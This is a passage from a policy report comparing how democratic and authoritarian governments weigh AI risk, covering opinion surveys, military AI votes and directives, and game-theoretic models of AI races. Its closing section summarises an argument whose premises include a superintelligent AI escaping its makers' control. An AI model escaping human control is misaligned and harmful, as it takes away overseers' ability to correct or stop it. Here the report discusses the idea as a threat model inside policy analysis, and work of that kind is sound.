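| Brazil | 44% | 54% | 48% |
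| Hungary | 37% | 45% | 33% |
| Germany | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 33% | 39% |
| United States | 35% | 29% | 50% |
| France | 33% | 32% | 35% |

People in China and the Gulf were much more positive about AI than Americans and Europeans. Over 80% of Chinese respondents felt optimistic about it, and only 43% felt worried. But the wording of the question matters a good deal. When asked about specific dangers, such as hacking and job losses, 67% of Chinese respondents expressed at least moderate concern. That was the lowest share among the 47 countries, but the range was fairly narrow, with a high of 87% in Greece.

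Polls by the research firm Ipsos show the same broad contrast. China and Saudi Arabia were the most optimistic countries in its 2022 survey, according to Zhang. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that in its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most. Democracy does not easily explain why people in these English-speaking countries worry more than people in Germany and South Korea, which are also democracies.

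### Why Chinese answers may mislead

Some people in China will avoid telling a stranger that the government's safeguards are inadequate, even if they believe it, because that would be criticising the government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this effect for a related question in a 2024 study in the China Quarterly. When they asked Chinese citizens directly, more than 90% said they supported the Communist Party. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

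Saying that AI is worrying is much less risky for Chinese respondents than saying that the party has failed to control it, so the 69% who called safeguards adequate probably needs a larger discount for self-censorship than the 43% who said they were worried. The same problem affects the Saudi and Emirati answers. In democracies, Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were usually more likely to trust their country to regulate AI, so people there also seem to be judging the government as well as the technology.

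Survey answers can mislead even when they are honest. If Drexel and Kelley are right that censorship makes people forget disasters, some Chinese respondents will sincerely underestimate the danger because they haven't heard about past failures. Their optimism would give the government little reason to be careful, but it would not show that they had weighed the risks and accepted them.

### Income, growth or government?

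The six countries most consistently positive about AI in the Melbourne survey were China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In emerging economies as a whole, half of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. The broader difference in attitudes remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI, which may fill gaps in health care and help their countries grow.

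This fits the data better than regime type does, but not perfectly. India and Nigeria hold competitive elections, and their publics are about as enthusiastic about AI as those of the Gulf monarchies. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, though, so its enthusiasm could also support the regime explanation. South Korea is a better test because it is undisputedly a democracy, and only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited. Hungary, the one EU member that V-Dem classes as an autocracy, resembles its democratic neighbours. In Pew's survey, 33% of Hungarians were more concerned than excited, compared with 37% of Poles.

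Income alone doesn't explain why people in the Emirates, which is richer than much of Europe, are far more optimistic about AI, or why people in Brazil, which is much poorer than Germany, are more worried. Recent growth may explain more than wealth. People in China, India and the Gulf have seen their lives improve as new technology arrived, whereas Brazilians and Italians have had long periods of slow growth. The surveys don't test this directly. Poushter and colleagues report a strong correlation with national income (0.81), but it is for how much people have heard about AI, not how they feel about it.

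### When worry changes policy

Public concern seems to have changed policy in the European Union early in 2026. Manipulated sexual images, and possibly child sexual abuse material, appeared on X, where users had access to the Grok chatbot. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January. The Omnibus, which otherwise gave companies more time, then added a ban on AI systems that make such material, in force from 2 December. Officials might have acted without an outcry, but the public could object to a specific harm that few companies would openly defend.

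Britain, by contrast, has no law on frontier models, although its public is worried. In Pew's survey, 39% of Britons were mainly concerned about AI and 13% were mainly excited, and only a third of those in the Melbourne survey thought existing safeguards were adequate. Their unease is mostly about AI in general, so ministers can't learn from it which models to restrict or how. A frontier bill would also annoy the US government and the companies whose investment Britain wants, and voters rarely punish a government for failing to prevent something that hasn't happened.

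American opinion has changed much less than American policy. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% of adults were mainly concerned in 2021, and 52% in both 2023 and June 2026. Federal policy changed direction twice between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, so the level of concern can't explain those changes. Concern may matter more when voters connect it with a recent event or an election.

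### Nine governments compared

The table below sorts what these governments have done by the four grades of evidence. It covers catastrophic risk unless otherwise noted. A dash means that public evidence is missing or too thin to support a judgement. Most dashes are in the last column because few of these states have a frontier developer.

| State | Form of government | What leaders say | Binding rules | Enforcement | Speed or capability given up |
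|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Authoritarian | Warnings about loss of control | Mostly on content; agent standard unfinished | Strict on content | Some hacking skills, for unclear reasons |
| United States | Democratic | Mostly against regulation | State laws on disclosure | One disputed federal order | Two models, for less than three weeks |
| European Union | Almost all democracies | More about growth since 2025 | Duties for the most advanced models | Powers since August 2026 | — |
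| United Kingdom | Democratic | More about security than safety | No frontier law | Voluntary testing only | — |
| South Korea | Democratic | — | Risk management for the largest models | Fines suspended at first | — |
| Japan | Democratic | Mostly about promoting AI | A law without penalties | — | — |
| United Arab Emirates | Authoritarian | Mostly about leadership and adoption | Privacy law, not catastrophic risk | Often loose on privacy | — |
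| Saudi Arabia | Authoritarian | Mostly about growth | — | — | — |
| Russia | Authoritarian | Fear of foreign dominance | Exemptions for experiments | — | — |

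## Do the two kinds of government differ over military AI?

The European Union's AI Act, the strictest law in the comparison above, exempts military systems. A government can therefore be strict with AI companies and permissive with its own armed forces. Armies already use AI to recommend targets and steer drones, and some are building autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. For an army, caution mostly means accepting a slower or weaker attack to keep a person in control of it.

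### Machines that obey

Authoritarian rulers have a particular reason to want autonomous weapons, because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and told elite troops to prepare to storm the Russian parliament. The commanders refused, which robots could not have done, and the coup collapsed. A ruler who may one day need to fire on his own people has more use for autonomous weapons than a leader who expects to leave office after losing an election.

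The same distrust could make him unwilling to delegate anything. Somebody has to write an autonomous weapon's software, and that person, or a hacker, might turn the weapon against him. Replacing a general he distrusts with such a weapon would leave him dependent on a programmer whose work he doesn't understand. Harari gives the similar example of Tiberius, who got rid of one dangerous subordinate by promoting another.

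China's government has strong reasons both to automate its military and to hold back. The Communist Party has political officers share command with military ones, and a political officer has no time to object to a weapon that acts within seconds. But Xi also seems to distrust his commanders. China's military press has complained for years that some commanders can't judge a situation or make decisions, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. A leader in Xi's position might automate more to rely less on his generals, or less because he trusts nobody to run the machines.

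Authoritarian rulers also differ in how much they fear their officers. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared several armies in her 2015 book *The Dictator's Army*. Leaders who worried about coups tightly controlled their commanders, and their armies fought worse as a result. North Vietnam's leaders were authoritarian but felt secure, and they let their officers use their own judgement. If rulers treat military AI as they treat officers, fear of a coup should predict their choices about it better than authoritarian rule does.

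### Who could launch in a nuclear war

Armies faced a version of this choice long before AI. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described it in the early 1990s as a conflict between "always" and "never". Leaders want nuclear weapons always to fire when they order it and never to fire otherwise, and measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. Feaver distinguished two ways of handling the conflict:

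- Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to launch to themselves, for example with locks that only they can open. An officer can't start a war alone, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may prevent any reply.
- Under delegative control, officers can launch by themselves in some circumstances. A surprise attack is then less likely to prevent a reply, but an officer may launch by mistake or against orders.

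He expected leaders to prefer assertive control when they distrusted their officers, and delegative control when they would have little time to respond to an attack. Distrust of officers is probably more common under authoritarian rule, but response time depends on geography and the enemy's missiles.

In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower, an elected president and former general, approved in principle letting senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach the president. The commanders had instructions by the end of 1959, and Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. Americans learned the details only in the 1990s, from declassified documents, so voters could not object to an arrangement that made an unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

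The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. By most accounts it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and shaking of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked whether the lines to the high command still worked.
3. If there had been explosions and the lines were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
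4. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners also considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it, according to *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War. Even rulers who trusted few people left the last step to humans. There was also a safety argument for Perimeter, since a leader who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to rush a launch on an unclear warning.

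Both governments thought that an enemy might destroy their leadership in minutes, and they accepted a greater chance of an unintended launch to make sure that they could strike back. The Americans passed launch authority down to commanders all over the world, whereas the Soviets released it only after a machine had checked that certain conditions were met. This difference fits Feaver's theory fairly well.

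Feaver's conflict remains with AI, but the risk of a malfunction replaces the risk of a disloyal officer. A machine can act when the capital is silent and has no ambitions of its own, but it can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

### Votes at the United Nations

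The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, so this comparison treats them only as official statements, but they are useful because nearly every government has to take a position on the same text. The table lists the results and counts India as a democracy, although V-Dem does not.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Democracies against | Authoritarian states against |
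|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | India | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | None | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, United States | Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Israel, United States | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, United States | Burundi, North Korea, Russia |
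| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, France, Israel, United Kingdom, United States | Burundi, Central African Republic, North Korea, Russia |

The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and the 2025 figures from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* dates the 2026 vote to 29 October. The full Assembly usually votes in December, so this was probably the vote in its disarmament committee, on which every member state sits.

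Most governments of both kinds supported rules on autonomous weapons. V-Dem classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies, so dozens of authoritarian governments must have been among the 164 supporters in 2025. Nine authoritarian states and four democracies voted against or abstained that year. That is roughly one in ten authoritarian states and one in twenty democracies, so the difference was small.

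China has abstained each time. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. She told Excélsior that China favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, which commits it to nothing for now. China neither opposed nor abstained on the broader 2025 resolution about military AI, while the United States voted against it.

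*Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the countries that abstained in 2024. Each borders Russia or Ukraine, which suggests that fear of Russia also influences votes. A country that expects to fight a larger army may want drones to make up for the soldiers it lacks. But fear of Russia can't be the whole explanation, since Finland has a long border with Russia and didn't abstain, and of the six, only Poland abstained again a year later.

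American policy changed with the president. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported the general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. Its delegation objected that the 2025 text might lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" of the technology.

A government may vote against a resolution without wanting to do what it forbids. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

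### Talks in Geneva

Governments are discussing possible binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted a draft from the Dutch chair as a basis for negotiation, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 members of the convention agreed that month on a text that defines these weapons.

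They got little further in November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding rules. After a night of argument, the members promised to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding. Because the convention requires consensus, one state can hold up the others, and Russian objections over procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

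Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames a few "highly-militarised states" for weakening an earlier resolution as well. The campaign group has an obvious interest, but the Geneva talks support its claim. Two democracies and an authoritarian state that agree on little else took the same side there, and all three have advanced weapons industries.

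### Who signed at the summits

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals with military AI more broadly. Governments sign voluntary declarations there, and no state can block the others from signing.

| Summit | States that endorsed the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Signed | Declined |
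| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Declined | Declined |

Israel attended the meeting in The Hague but didn't sign the declaration, and the hosts had not invited Russia. The declaration was vague, which made it easy for China to accept. The Seoul text was more specific and included human control over nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the signatories in A Coruña, who accepted twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command.

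The two most powerful countries, China and the United States, had very different governments, but both signed at first and later declined. China had the same leader throughout, while the United States had a new one when it declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments wanted responsible limits but were afraid of restricting themselves more than their adversaries did.

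### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers have to test the weapons in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them.

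The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The level of judgement it considers appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. This exception matters a good deal because an unreliable weapon would be most tempting during a war. Still, the directive names the officials who must approve a weapon, which gives legislators and reporters someone to question.

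Later policy has put more weight on speed. Under Biden, the Pentagon set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, wrote in an AI strategy in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He left the directive in place, but an official who reads both documents will see that moving too fast is safer for his career than moving too slowly. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Congress had not passed two June bills that would protect human judgement in warfare.

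Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic arose from a dispute over military contracts. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful uses to allow. A private company in a democracy could openly refuse its own military on safety grounds, but the government punished it for doing so.

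### China's narrow ban and its officers' doubts

China has published nothing as detailed as the American directive. It told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them by five characteristics. Two were that no human could intervene at any point during the mission and that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Under this definition, the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch. It would restrict China very little, since few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop.

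In a later paper, from 2021, Chinese diplomats wrote that military AI should stay under human control. That is closer to the American position, but it is a diplomatic statement, while the directive is an order to Pentagon staff. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may have strict internal rules that it keeps secret.

Chinese military writers are less confident about AI than the official enthusiasm for "intelligentised" warfare suggests. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on the subject for a 2024 study. The writers, who included PLA officers and defence engineers, worried that enemies could deceive AI systems, that the systems would fail when given unfamiliar data, and that commanders couldn't tell why a system had recommended something. Some feared that AI would escalate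 a crisis.

The writers published these doubts openly, which counts a little against the theory that authoritarian states suppress bad news. But it is presumably safer to write that a technology is unreliable than that a particular general bought a bad weapon. The doubts also don't amount to restraint, because most of the writers wanted better data, sensors and testing so that the PLA could use AI more. American officers who worry about unreliable software want much the same.

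China's nuclear forces also face pressure to be ready to launch quickly. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, an extremely assertive form of control. In recent years the Pentagon's annual reports on China have described preparations to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy missiles land. If the reports are right, Chinese leaders will have only minutes to decide, and more reason to let software interpret sensor data.

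### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting, along with a line about developing military AI prudently. They signed nothing, but each government can cite the other's summary if it goes back on the commitment. The commitment also has some support in US law. In December 2024, Congress stated in a defence act that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

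The commitment covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. Klare notes that experts fear false or corrupted data could enter nuclear command systems through AI and lead to a hasty launch. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system falsely reported an attack would still have kept the promise made in Lima. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew the warning system was new and crude, and an officer may find it harder to doubt one that is nearly always right.

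The understanding of November 2026 covers a wider subject but is less firmly recorded. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described it in a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the two men agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd. Xi's words in the Chinese account that Rediff carried are about AI in general and don't mention military decisions.

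Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the two halves of his sentence set different standards. Only the first would forbid a drone from picking out and destroying a single truck, because that is a military decision but hardly a major one. The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each target, watches and can intervene, or only switches the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week.

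If the two governments published an agreed text, defined a major military action, and ordered their forces to follow the text, outsiders could check whether the orders existed. It would be much harder to tell whether troops obeyed them, because a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

### Regime type, military rank and war

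Military power predicts votes on autonomous weapons better than regime type does. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, including Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having them, five opposed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained, compared with eight of the UN's other 184 members. That gap, more than half against about 4%, is far wider than the one between democracies and authoritarian states. Strong military powers have more to lose from a ban, whether they are democratic or authoritarian.

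Regime type may still matter among the nine nuclear-armed states. Britain, France and India neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, while Russia and North Korea voted against it and China abstained. But Pakistan, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, also neither opposed it nor abstained, and Israel and the United States voted against it. With so few countries, one or two different votes would remove the pattern.

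Whether a country is at war predicts its army's use of autonomous weapons better than it predicts its government's votes on them. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine, the Palestinian territories, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars as places where forces have used autonomous weapons, mainly drones. In Ukraine the reason is largely technical. Pilots steer attack drones by radio, and Russian jamming often cuts the link just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian engineers therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine's army is short of soldiers and drones, so it won't easily give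 up this software.

Russia faces the same jamming and has moved in the same direction. It has used fully autonomous drones to kill, according to The Times of Israel, while Ukrainian companies are trying to build swarms. Ukraine is an imperfect example of a democracy, since it postponed its elections under martial law and Freedom House rates it only partly free. But its voters freely chose the government that fielded these drones and signed the declaration in A Coruña.

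Israel shows how little human involvement can mean under pressure. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers were right, a human was involved in every decision, as Bessent's formula requires, but often only briefly.

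The public knows about Lavender because serving officers spoke to journalists, and authoritarian armies may have taken similar risks without outsiders learning of them. But even after this exposure, Israel voted against binding rules in 2025 and 2026.

Neither military strength nor war explains the change in American policy. The United States had the world's strongest armed forces both in 2024, when it supported the military AI resolution, and in 2025, when it opposed one.

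## How does a difference in caution change a race?

If one government fears an AI disaster more than its rival does, its fear might slow both governments down, or it might only make the more fearful one lose the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when to expect each outcome.

### A worried state and an unworried one

Two states each decide whether to race towards a very powerful AI or hold back. Both value winning the race at 1, losing it at 0.2 and mutual restraint at 0.6. A disaster is worth 0 to both, whoever causes it. If both race, each is equally likely to win. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

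The two states disagree about the danger. The worried state thinks a disaster is 50% likely if one side races and 70% likely if both do. The unworried state puts these risks at 10% and 20%. Multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability shows what each state can expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Worried state holds back | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Worried state races | 0.50 | 0.18 |
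| Unworried state holds back | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Unworried state races | 0.90 | 0.48 |

For example, the worried state puts the chance of avoiding disaster at 30% if both race. If they avoid it, the worried state is equally likely to win or lose, which is worth 0.6 on average, so racing is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to it.

The worried state does better by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Its decision depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival's restraint:

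value of holding back = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

value of racing = 0.5p + 0.18(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.44, so the worried state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to do the same.

The unworried state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two such states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race and get an expected payoff of 0.48 each, although both would prefer the 0.60 they would get if both held back.

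When the worried state faces the unworried one, both race. The unworried state has no reason to hold back, and because it will race, the worried state expects a payoff of 0.18 from racing too and only 0.10 from holding back. Better information about its rival wouldn't help the worried state, because it would only confirm that the rival will race.

Even greater fear changes the result, though perhaps not as a cautious government would want. If the worried state puts the danger of joint racing at 90%, racing against a rival that also races is worth only 0.06 to it, so it leaves the unworried state to race alone. By the worried state's estimate, this lowers the risk of disaster from 90% to 50%, but the less careful state is now building the AI. The unworried state's expected payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.90, so it gains from convincing its rival that nothing will make it stop.

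Raising the unworried state's estimate of the danger of racing alone from 10% to 30% would not change its behaviour. If its rival held back, it would do the same only if its estimate were above 40%, because only then would racing be worth less than the 0.6 it gets when both hold back. One government can therefore be sincerely more concerned than another without this affecting the race.

Enmity also affects whether a state holds back. It is how much worse the state thinks it would be for its rival to win than for nobody to win, which is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in this example. If the worried state thought losing was as bad as a disaster, it would need to be 60% confident of its rival's restraint before holding back. If it valued losing at 0.4, about 9% confidence would be enough.

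Regime type could affect a race even if it had no effect on caution, because governments may fear losing more when their rival has a different kind of regime. An elected government may think that a world dominated by a one-party state would be almost as bad as an AI catastrophe, and a ruling party may expect to lose power if it loses the race. Two democracies that feared AI just as much would probably find it easier to hold back.

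### How a lead buys safety

In the worked example, a state either races or holds back. Real developers can also race with more or fewer precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in a 2016 article, *Racing to the Precipice*. Their race works like this:

1. Chance gives each team a level of capability.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
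3. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first.
4. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Somebody always wins in this model, so enmity measures how much worse a rival's safe victory is for a team than its own.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability. The team behind can overtake if it gives up slightly more safety than the amount by which the leader is ahead. This is worthwhile whenever the leader's safety level is greater than its lead divided by the enmity. The leader can therefore afford only this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

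safety = lead ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% risk of disaster. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would double the safety level to 0.8 and cut the risk to 20%. This gives some support to American officials who say that a country has to stay ahead to be able to take precautions, though it assumes that the leader will use its lead to be safer.

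More knowledge about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an enmity of 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the model gives a 50% risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67%. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that sacrificing a little safety would put it in front, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to prevent this. Adding teams also increases the danger, partly because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer. With five teams, the risk rises to 80% when no team knows any capability and 83% when every team knows them all.

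This result is about knowing how capable a rival is. Knowing how cautious a rival is can have the opposite effect, since the worried state in the first example holds back only when it is confident enough that its rival will too.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also studied uncertainty and information in a 2024 article on technology races between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites both articles for the view that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when neither is ahead, and that reducing the value of winning makes restraint easier.

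### When the country behind cuts corners

A race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, both decide whether to use the version they have or wait until they understand the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology safely.

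The state that is behind can wait and hope to catch up, or it can try to win by gambling on technology that it doesn't yet understand. It gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise it waits. Stafford and colleagues compare a state that gambles to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough for a shortcut to work.

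When both conditions hold, the risk of disaster can fall if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better and no longer needs to gamble on one it understands less well. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a state that would otherwise have waited joins in. A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may rush to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

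These results give a reason for Drexel and Kelley's claim that challengers accept more risk. If China is months behind the United States but has capable models, it may be the kind of laggard that takes more risks.

The results also complicate the case for American chip controls. Widening the gap could leave China too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile, but it could also make a patient China desperate enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

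Enmity is the only factor in their model that never lowers the risk, since a state cuts corners only because it dislikes the prospect of its rival winning. Greater capability or safer technology can raise or lower the risk, depending on the other conditions. They expect that Britain would not take great risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

### Why safer technology can invite more risk

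Safety research can backfire if it makes a dangerous technology look safe enough to use. In one of the draft's examples, where enmity is fairly low, the two states never use their most powerful technology if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the laggard catches up. Below that, they use it at every stage. Engineers who reduced the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

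The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose two worried states trust each other enough to hold back, so there is no risk of disaster. New research then lowers the risk from 50% to 30% if one state races, and from 70% to 45% if both do. Racing is now worth more than holding back whether the rival holds back (0.70 compared with 0.60) or races (0.33 compared with 0.14). Both states therefore race, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 45%.

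This doesn't mean that safety research is usually harmful. If the states were already racing, the same improvement would cut the risk from 70% to 45%. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are often already using the dangerous technology. Large improvements are better than small ones. In the draft's example, the overall danger eventually becomes very low if engineers keep making the technology safer.

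### Short races and long ones

Two governments that fear a disaster equally might still differ in caution if one expects the race to end sooner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 virtual developers who tend to copy more successful ones. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and advance more slowly. Unsafe developers advance faster but risk a setback that destroys everything they have gained.

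In a short race, the final prize is worth much more than anything a developer earns along the way, so speed matters most. If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on how likely a careless developer is to suffer a setback:

- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and developers are better off on average than if all of them were safe.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development still spreads, although they would be better off if everyone were safe.
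- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation.

Han and colleagues also include developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. In a short race, this threat to retaliate does little to protect safe behaviour. In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe developers do better as long as unsafe ones are likely enough to suffer setbacks or be caught. A government that expects superintelligence within two years may therefore take risks that it would reject if it expected to wait twenty.

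In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report similar results when others share the harm. But the model has 100 developers who copy the successful ones, so it resembles an industry more than a contest between two governments. Two governments can't observe dozens of other races and learn from them.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

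Some writers argue that racing to superintelligence would be against a state's own interests. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, begin with the assumptions behind the American case for racing, and argue that these lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this.
2. A rival about to lose would have good reason to attack the project or steal its results.
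3. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that made it if it escaped control, and haste would make an escape more likely.
4. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country.
5. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and race only if it expects the other to race.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, far less than the 44% in the earlier example. They conclude that states could cooperate even if they could check on each other only imperfectly.

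The low threshold depends on the assumption that racing is disastrous for everyone. A government that thinks it can control the AI, and that its rival won't dare attack, would value racing alone at much more than 2. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, no amount of trust would make it hold back. The argument therefore works best when both governments are already worried, and unequal caution seriously weakens it.

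Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which even a worried government would race. Suppose the US government believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, that China has a 20% chance of building one if the US doesn't, and that either outcome would be equally bad. It would then build the superintelligence, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

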